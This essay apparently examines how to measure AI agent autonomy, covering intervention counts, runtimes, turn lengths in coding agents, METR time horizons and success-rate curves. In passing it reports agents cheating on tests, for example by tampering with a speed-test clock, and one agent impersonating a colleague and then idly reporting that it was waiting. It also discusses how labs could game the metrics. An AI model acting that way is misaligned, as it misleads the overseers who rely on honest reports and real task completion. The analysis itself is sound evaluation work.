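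The objections to the measure have some substance, although companies with poor scores have an obvious motive to complain. Fenwick argues that it rewards testing in easy conditions, and favours driving on real roads over simulation even where simulation would teach the company more. Fenwick also criticises the lack of guidance on how to describe a disengagement. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* found that companies had "serious wiggle room" in reporting. More worryingly, a 2019 blog post by brad, *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, argued that the score pushed companies towards unsafe behaviour, since a safety driver who hesitates to take over keeps the number of disengagements down.

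Cruise's record for 2017 shows how hard the figures are to interpret. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* reports that Cruise's cars were in 21 of the 27 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in the state, and that the company reported more crashes than disengagements in both September and October. Drivers may have failed to take over when they should have, or other people may have driven into Cruise's cars, which no takeover would have prevented. Cruise attributed its record at least partly to the traffic in San Francisco, where its cars drove more than 125,000 of their 131,676 test miles. A company testing a worse system on quiet suburban roads could have had fewer crashes and fewer disengagements.

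None of this proves that companies manipulated their counts, and the reports have defenders. Claims Journal (2020) called them selective and self-reported, but also "the only standardized measure" of the technology. Jalopnik criticized them too, but considered them some of the best public data. The 2016 reports described 2,578 failures at nine companies, and IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* valued them for showing where companies were testing and what was going wrong. A study for the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) used the reports to look for the limitations of automated driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2026) was still publishing them in February, covering a year in which companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles.

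Consumer Watchdog argued more simply from the same data that if human drivers still have to take over, the cars aren't ready to drive without them. This argument holds up against most of the companies' objections because it requires only that some of the takeovers were necessary, not that two companies' rates are comparable. The critics of ranking companies by a single rate are mostly right, and the defenders are right that the public learns something from the underlying reports.

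An AI lab could publish the same kind of record, listing the reason for each intervention, how difficult the task was and whether the work passed. Critics would raise similar objections if the total number of interventions became a score, because a lab could lower the total by giving its agents easier tasks or by letting engineers label corrections as "clarifications".

A lab might want a high or a low count of interventions, depending on how the count is used. Self-driving companies wanted low counts, and so would an AI lab that had promised an automated researcher by a certain date. But if a low count triggered a pause, a lab that wanted to continue would prefer a high one, and could get it by leaving permission requests switched on. Counting only corrections, on tasks chosen by an outside evaluator, would prevent this easy way of inflating the count, but an engineer could still correct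 an agent that was doing fine.

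## How long do agents work unsupervised?

Anyone who logs interventions can also work out how long the agent ran between them. News reports often confuse this with other measurements given in hours. Kahn, for example, wrote that OpenAI's finding about interventions covered tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but OpenAI had grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. The same article described 3.1 days of agent running time as "more than three days of research output", although an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

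### Five quantities

Suppose the engineer starts four agents at nine o'clock on four unrelated jobs, each of which would take a skilled person eight hours. Each agent finishes at eleven, after 100 steps with no human input.

| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Clock time between human inputs | 2 hours |
| Total runtime of all agents | 4 × 2 = 8 hours |
| Steps | 4 × 100 = 400 |
| Human task time | 8 hours per job |
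| Time horizon | Unknown |

The two eight-hour figures here are unrelated. The total runtime is eight hours because four agents ran at once for two hours each. The human task time is eight hours because the jobs are hard, regardless of how long the agents took.

The number of steps an agent takes and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and writes measure its activity, but reveal little about the difficulty of its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test in which agents manage a simulated vending business. Its runs exceed 20 million tokens, but the individual decisions are simple.

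The time horizon is unknown because evaluators need success rates on tasks of many different lengths to estimate it. METR says the time horizon is not how long agents can act autonomously. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could easily divide them up. The engineer's four jobs therefore total 32 hours of human work but don't count as a 32-hour task.

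### Turn lengths in Claude Code

In its February study of Claude Code, Anthropic also measured how long Claude works in each turn before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, but the very longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

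It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions, and people may have returned from hobby projects over the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

Later figures come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to log their work with coding agents publicly. Between January and September 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was 55 minutes. That is longer than Anthropic's figure for January, but these developers are early adopters and may use agents differently from Anthropic's customers. Within the dataset, the median turn length stayed about the same and the longest turns fluctuated, so the dataset is weak evidence that unsupervised runs kept getting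 longer during 2026.

The fluctuation is unsurprising because so few turns exceed the 99.9th percentile. The developers wrote about 229,000 prompts over eight months, so if each prompt started one turn, at most about 229 turns were that long, or six or seven a week. A handful of people leaving their agents running during lunch could change the figure. Anthropic has far more data, but its trend also covers only the longest one in a thousand turns.

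### Do people hold the agents back?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It argues that better models alone should have caused a jump in the longest turns at each release, whereas these turns grew smoothly across releases, and that its own employees came to intervene less often. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, though Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

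The 42-minute turn and the five-hour task may represent the same amount of work, because the first is measured in Claude's working time and the second in a person's. If Claude worked about seven times as fast as a person (300 minutes ÷ 42), it could finish a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn, and the most ambitious users would already be using the model to its measured limit. METR says only that agents are typically "several times faster" than people on tasks they complete, so seven is possible but not established.

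At the same speed, a median turn of 45 seconds would correspond to about five minutes of human work. This is far below five hours, but it doesn't show that people are holding the model back, since many requests are small. In the data that Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific request was to explain existing code, which a more capable model would not need longer to do. Turns averaged 6.3 minutes for requests to write code and 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test it.

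Users also have good reasons to do some long tasks themselves. At a 50 percent success rate, half the attempts fail, and METR's tests have clear instructions and no real-world consequences. An engineer who won't let a model with that success rate work on a production system may understand its abilities well.

The smooth growth is also weaker evidence than it looks. People take time to switch to a new model and learn what it can do, so a sudden improvement in the model could gradually change how they use it. The decline after mid-January is better evidence that turn length depends on users, because the models had presumably not become less capable. But it doesn't show how much longer the models could have worked.

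A more direct test of how long agents can work is to run them without a user. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft of a research paper. The agents received no research advice and made no permission requests. A separate management agent sent only fixed messages, mostly to restart the work after it hit usage limits. Even the shortest run was more than eight times as long as the longest turns in Anthropic's range, which lasted 45 minutes. Some agents can apparently work much longer than Claude Code users usually let them, though a finished draft isn't necessarily good research. Anthropic is probably right that there is some overhang, but we can't tell from its data how large it is.

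### How to get three agent-workdays from half-hour runs

OpenAI publishes total agent runtime instead of turn lengths. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October. The August figure may sound like three additional researchers, as Jungco noted in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), but it could also sound like one agent working for three days.

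Neither follows from the figures. In the table, a researcher keeps four agents busy and gives each one a new instruction every half hour.

| | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Total runtime (× 8) | 24.8 hours | 45.6 hours |
| Runtime per agent (÷ 4) | 6.2 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Half-hour turns per agent | About 12 | About 23 |

No agent in this example works alone for more than 30 minutes. To reach the August figure, the researcher would have to write to one of the agents about every ten minutes during an eight-hour day, which is tiring but possible. The October figure is harder to explain with only four agents, because 11.4 hours is longer than a normal working day. Some agents probably ran into the evening, or researchers used more of them. More than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

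Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, which OpenAI includes when it counts how many agents are running at the same time. If total runtime also includes subagents, an agent that works for half an hour alongside four subagents would add 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 hours, even though the researcher wrote only one instruction.

Individual use also varies widely around the average. Johnston and colleagues found that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. For employees at the 99th percentile, the recent daily average was about 71 hours, equivalent to almost three agents running around the clock. These figures include pauses of up to 30 minutes between a model's responses, so an agent that waits 25 minutes for a test to finish counts as active throughout.

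OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) presents agent runtimes under the heading "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks", alongside a chart of how long tasks would take a person. By May, about a quarter of the individual users OpenAI sampled had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, though the agents may have finished many of those requests in a fraction of that time.

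### Skill shortens runs and failure lengthens them

According to METR, agents are faster than people because they often write a program in one go where a person would work through several versions, they need to look up fewer things, and many of them write code faster. Such improvements shorten runs, but so can generating output faster, which requires no gain in skill. Anthropic's "Fast Mode" generates a model's output 2.5 times faster, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the agent spent the whole turn generating output.

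Failure can lengthen the time an agent works unsupervised. Wang and colleagues distinguish the *required* horizon, the amount of work a task needs, from the *realised* horizon, the amount the agent actually does. An agent that fails repeatedly can perform 80 operations on a task that needs 20. If each operation takes a minute, it works unsupervised for 80 minutes and a competent agent for 20, so a ranking by duration would put the worse agent first.

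In their main example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. Its length was close to the 99.9th percentile for Claude Code in September 2025.

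A model that works longer than another doesn't necessarily improve its results more. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), agents revised robot programs after feedback. DeepSeek V4 had the longest sessions and took the most turns, but the success rate of its programs rose by only 6 points. GPT-6 Sol's rose by 20 points in sessions of about three minutes. These gains can't be used to rank the models by skill, because a model that starts with better programs has less room to improve.

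An agent may stop too early, so a short run isn't proof of skill either. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent sometimes ended its turn after submitting a job, before there was any result to look at. The researchers fixed most such faults by editing the agent's instructions, without changing the model.

Developers can also produce long runs on purpose. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), software kept an agent running for tens of hours by replying "Please don't stop" whenever it stopped and telling it to carry on with whatever it wanted to do. The software also reset the agent every hour, because after a few hours the agent tended to become less active and fall into idle loops. A company could quickly copy this set-up to report a long run.

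### How much work builds up before anyone looks?

Duration is more useful as a measure of supervision. If an engineer checks on an agent every two hours, a mistake can affect up to two hours of work before anyone can notice it. With the four agents from the first example, eight hours of agent work accumulate between checks. That is equivalent to 32 hours of human work, which the engineer would struggle to review properly in an afternoon. Faster agents make this worse because they do more work between checks.

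Mistakes also tend to start early. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically entered 18 percent of the way through. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. At those proportions, the error in an eight-hour run would enter after about an hour and a half, and the failure would become visible more than five hours later. Most of the runs were far shorter than that, and Claude annotated them, so the proportions may not hold for long research tasks. In 72 percent of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure. In most of those runs no agent acted on the evidence, but a person checking halfway through might have.

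How much work agents do unsupervised depends on the number of agents as well as the time between checks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes oversight of agents as one of three things the public should be able to track. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's own numbers. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. Engineers also see the results of the agents they run themselves, so people look at much more than those 50 transcripts. Anthropic's agents were already producing more than people could read in August, even though the company found no part of its AI research that Claude was doing fully autonomously.

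## How are 50 and 80 percent time horizons calculated?

METR's time horizon avoids the problems with running time because it depends only on whether the agent succeeds and how long the same tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR has since changed the tasks more than the calculation.

### Tasks, people and runs

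The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97, from the HCAST collection, take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

In one of the shortest tasks, the agent picks the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every task, which makes the results consistent but rules out work that only an expert could judge.

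METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* completion times. If three people take one, three and nine hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 27 (1 × 3 × 9), or three hours. The ordinary average would be 4.3 hours, because the slowest person has more influence on it.

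Failed attempts don't count towards the human time. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so almost half were excluded. When METR has no usable time for a task, it uses an estimate, as it did for 21 tasks in the first suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite rely on estimates.

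METR then connects the model to a "scaffold", the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and tests the resulting agent on a small, separate set of tasks to fix spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite, about 1,000 runs in all. The original paper used eight runs per task. Nobody helps the agent during a run, so a time horizon describes success without human intervention.

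Some tasks produce a score, such as how much faster a program runs, and METR converts that score to a pass or a failure. For the RE-Bench tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

An agent can also pass by cheating, for example by tampering with the clock in a speed test. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

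### One curve, two horizons

METR now has a human time for each task and a set of passes and failures for the agent. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the predicted probability of success and *t* is the human task time. The fitting software sets *h* and β separately for each agent so that the curve matches that agent's results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

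The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of successes per failure. With natural logarithms it becomes:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An 80 percent success rate means four successes for every failure, so the 80% horizon is the task time at which the odds are four:

80% horizon = *h* ÷ 4^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1.

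| Human task time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 80 percent |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 67 percent |
| 1 hour | 1 | 50 percent |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 33 percent |
| 4 hours | 0.25 | 20 percent |

The agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR calculates it from the same curve as the 50% horizon, without running a separate test. A second agent with a slope of 0.5 could have the same 50% horizon of one hour, but its 80% horizon would be 60 ÷ 4² = 3.75 minutes, a quarter of the first agent's.

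Many tasks are variants of each other, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size. Four variants of one problem each count as half a task, or two tasks together. To calculate confidence intervals, METR draws random families, tasks within them and runs of those tasks, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting time horizons form the 95 percent confidence interval.

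METR says that a 50 percent success rate falls somewhere between passing half the tasks every time and passing every task half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the 26 models that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks, and retrying a failed task often won't help.

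### Why 50 percent?

The choice of 50 percent partly follows psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities, where a standard measure of a test question's difficulty is the ability at which a person has an even chance of answering it correctly. The 50 percent horizon is also the easiest to measure, because the success rate changes fastest at the midpoint of the curve, so a small error in that rate moves the horizon least.

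Suppose 5 percent of the tasks at every length are broken and nobody can pass them. An agent that would otherwise pass half of the one-hour tasks will pass only 47.5 percent. If we read the horizons directly from the success rates, the table's agent would have a 50% horizon of 54 minutes instead of 60, which is 10 percent too low. Its 80% horizon would be about 11 minutes instead of 15, or 25 percent too low. It would have no 99% horizon, since it could never pass more than 95 percent of the tasks.

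METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon partly because of this sensitivity to broken tasks. Measuring one would also require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are harder to get. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but this is an extrapolation from those two.

### From one hour to a working week

In March 2025, METR gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The forum commenter tdko recorded METR's results for several models from later that year.

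| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |

The ratio increases down the table, but four models are too few to establish that reliability was falling behind. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizons every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds.

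Progress then sped up, with a doubling time of 143 days when measured using only models from 2024. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, so it needed much longer ones. Its January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also removed flawed tasks, as described in an analysis of the update in *METR Time Horizons*, which puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old seven-month doubling time.

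Models almost immediately approached the limit of what the new suite could measure. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours after a correction in March, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

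In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes tasks that are more open-ended and would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models did worse where the work required judgment. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

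A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year, the same as in the January analysis. The time horizons themselves are also consistent. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February, seven months of growth at that rate would give 12 × 2^(7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 46 hours by September, when OpenAI was releasing Astra. That is close to a working week of about 40 hours. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the true figure for Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

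The week also falls between Cotra's two predictions for the end of 2026. In January, Cotra's median guess was 24 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, it was over 100 hours for tasks like those in METR's suite, if anyone could measure a time horizon that long. Cotra doubted that METR would be able to create enough suitable tasks. A more basic difficulty is that people can often split a month-long project among several workers, so it may be closer to a collection of shorter tasks than a single long one.

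### Fourteen tasks

The best-known statistical complaint about the first suite is that it had too few tasks near the frontier. For much of 2025, the leading models had 50% horizons of one to four hours, but the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this made the results noisy. Because the task topics were public, a company could also raise its model's horizon by training on a few subjects, perhaps without meaning to.

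The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed almost 60 percent of the tasks that took people one to two hours, so a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes seems too short. But it passed none of the tasks that took two to four hours. A logistic curve can't fall that abruptly without also being steep elsewhere, so the failures on a handful of longer tasks pulled the fitted curve below the model's actual success rate on tasks of half an hour to two hours.

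METR largely accepts that the figures for individual models are imprecise. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa wrote that the error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and was worse for Opus 4.5. The lower end of that model's interval was 1 hour and 49 minutes, and Kwa had "no idea" whether its true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Kwa also thought it made little sense to care whether a model was 10 or 20 percent better than the previous best. METR argues that the trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because if the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long but the growth between models will be about right.

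More long tasks should narrow the intervals, and METR has added some, but measuring a stronger model requires still longer ones. To find the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than that. Cotra counts 19 tasks in the January suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably. It failed every attempt on so few of them that the curve could plausibly cross 50 percent at many different lengths.

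The resulting interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans a factor of 12.5. That is about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. If a company had promised to pause at a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it would have been impossible to tell from METR's measurement whether Opus 4.6 had already reached it.

For strong models, this lack of long tasks reduces the accuracy of the 50% horizon more than that of the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a sixth to a quarter of 12 hours, it was two to three hours, and a flatter curve would make it shorter. The suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. But the long tasks still affect the 80% horizon through the slope of the curve, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

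### How long does the task really take?

The calculations so far treat the human times as correct, but these are often rough. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* questions the estimates for a task its author supplied, because METR's data gives 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and says the human times came from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers.

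When METR tested some of its own software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor an hour might therefore take a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. According to METR's January note, they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

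*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons, treating the human times as uncertain. This widened the models' confidence intervals by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, presumably because the people who succeeded were faster than average and had made the tasks look too short. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

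The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of this analysis, which supports METR's claim that the growth trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. But if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than estimated. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

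If all the human times are too short by the same factor, both horizons are too short by that factor and the ratio between them stays the same. Random errors in the human times distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. They mix hard tasks in with the supposedly short ones and easy tasks in with the supposedly long ones, which makes the curve flatter than it should be. The flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length, though its midpoint may hardly move.

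### What moves the 80 percent figure?

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the numbers in a fitted model from becoming extreme. The mistake had affected the slope of the curves. Fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on earlier ones, according to METR (2026). tdko noted that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12, while 80% horizons rose a little. This is what would happen if the penalty had made the curves too flat, since a steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together. METR also noted that there are many reasonable ways to vary the model.

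A separate criticism concerns tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI. Moss (2026) argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Moss distinguishes success on a typical task of a given length from average success across all tasks of that length.

The distinction makes little difference at 50 percent. Suppose an agent has even odds on a typical task, but half of the tasks are easier, with odds eight times better, and half are harder, with odds eight times worse. It passes 89 percent of the easy ones and 11 percent of the hard ones, an average of 50 percent. On shorter tasks, where the agent would pass a typical one 80 percent of the time, the same spread means it passes 97 percent of the easy ones and 33 percent of the hard ones, an average of only 65 percent. An evaluator who considered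 only typical tasks would get the 50 percent horizon right but make the 80 percent horizon much too long.

METR's figures probably don't contain an error this large. METR fits its curve to the pooled results of easy and hard tasks, which already averages over some of the differences in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also built a model that does this averaging explicitly, and for the strongest AI models its curve nearly coincides with a simple logistic one, which is evidence against a tenfold error for those models. The comparison isn't exact, though, because their logistic version uses a single slope for all AI models, while METR's headline figures use a separate slope for each.

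Nguyen and Fithian fitted each method to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. The single slope predicted better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With a single slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would be the same for every model. The increase in that ratio from 3.9 to 5.5 in the table of 2025 models could therefore be mostly noise in the slopes, in which case the apparent gap in reliability would be misleading.

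Nguyen and Fithian's main finding is that, in METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

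When they allowed the curve to bend, their predictions beat the single-slope version on all 12 scores, including those for the 80% horizon. Most of the gain came from older models with 50% horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates were outside METR's original confidence intervals. For most individual models, however, the improvement in prediction was too small to distinguish from chance.

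By 2025, the leading models' 50% horizons were well beyond the flat region, but their 80% horizons were inside it, at between 20 and 25 minutes for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. If a model's success rate fell only from 83 percent on two-minute tasks to 78 percent on 30-minute tasks, its 80% horizon would be about ten minutes. If the measured rates were three points too low, that horizon would drop to two minutes, and if they were three points too high, it would be over half an hour. In the earlier one-hour example, the same error near the middle of the curve would move the 50% horizon by about an eighth.

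Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the rapid growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each AI model, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how fast ability is growing than of the length of task a model can do. That would be a problem for a pause rule that sets its threshold in hours.

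The shape of future growth is also less certain than a straight line on the chart suggests. METR found that exponential growth fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend, and it sees no sign of slowing. But Moss found that four different trajectories, including some in which growth accelerates, fit the later data equally well. The trajectories differ mainly at horizons far longer than any METR has measured. Nguyen and Fithian also worry that longer tasks may include further stretches where difficulty barely rises with human time, or rises very steeply, and that a simple logistic fit would not reveal them.

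## How does success fall as tasks get longer?

METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 percent, but a pause rule might require 90 or 99 percent. Estimating those horizons from the published ones requires an assumption about how the success rate changes as tasks get longer. Several curves fit METR's results reasonably well but give very different time horizons at 99 percent.

### A half-life for agents

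The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model in response to METR's first results. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the human task time, the predicted success rate is:

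*p* = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one day would complete half of its one-day tasks, a quarter of its two-day tasks and an eighth of its three-day tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. To find the horizon for any other success rate, we solve for *t*:

*t* = *h* × (ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5)

For 80%, the expression in brackets is 0.223 ÷ 0.693 = 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Going from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by about ten, because when failures are rare, the chance of failure is nearly proportional to the length of the task.

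Ord attributes the fall in success to long tasks having many steps, all of which the agent has to get right. In his model, one 60-minute task has the same success rate as six 10-minute steps that must all succeed. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If the model is right, agents are probably also bad at recovering from their mistakes.

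Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curve and others worse, although they have only one adjustable number and the logistic has two. Ord did not run a formal comparison. A constant failure rate predicts that a model's 50% horizon will be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but the ratio was typically four to six. Ord reasonably attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of about four to noise, but noise alone should have put some models below 3.1. METR's regularisation mistake may explain part of the gap, if it made METR's curves too flat.

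### Extrapolating to 99 percent

The logistic curve can match a shorter 80% horizon because its slope, β, is adjustable. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, so if the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, then 4^(1/β) = 5 and 1/β is about 1.161. A 99% success rate means 99 successes for every failure, so the 99% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 99^1.161, or about 207.

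Hamilton (2026) tried a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds a shape number, *k*, to Ord's model:

*p* = 0.5^((*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises as the task goes on if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. When it falls, an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model in METR's data. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate.

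The table applies the three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The logistic and Weibull curves also match an 80% horizon of eight hours, which the constant-failure-rate curve can't match once its 50% horizon is set.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic | Weibull (*k* = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80 percent | 12.9 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
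| 90 percent | 6.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 99 percent | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |

The logistic and Weibull curves in the table give 99% horizons that differ by only a factor of two because they are set to agree at 80%. Curves fitted separately to METR's data need not agree at 80%, and Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is then one-twentieth as long as the logistic's.

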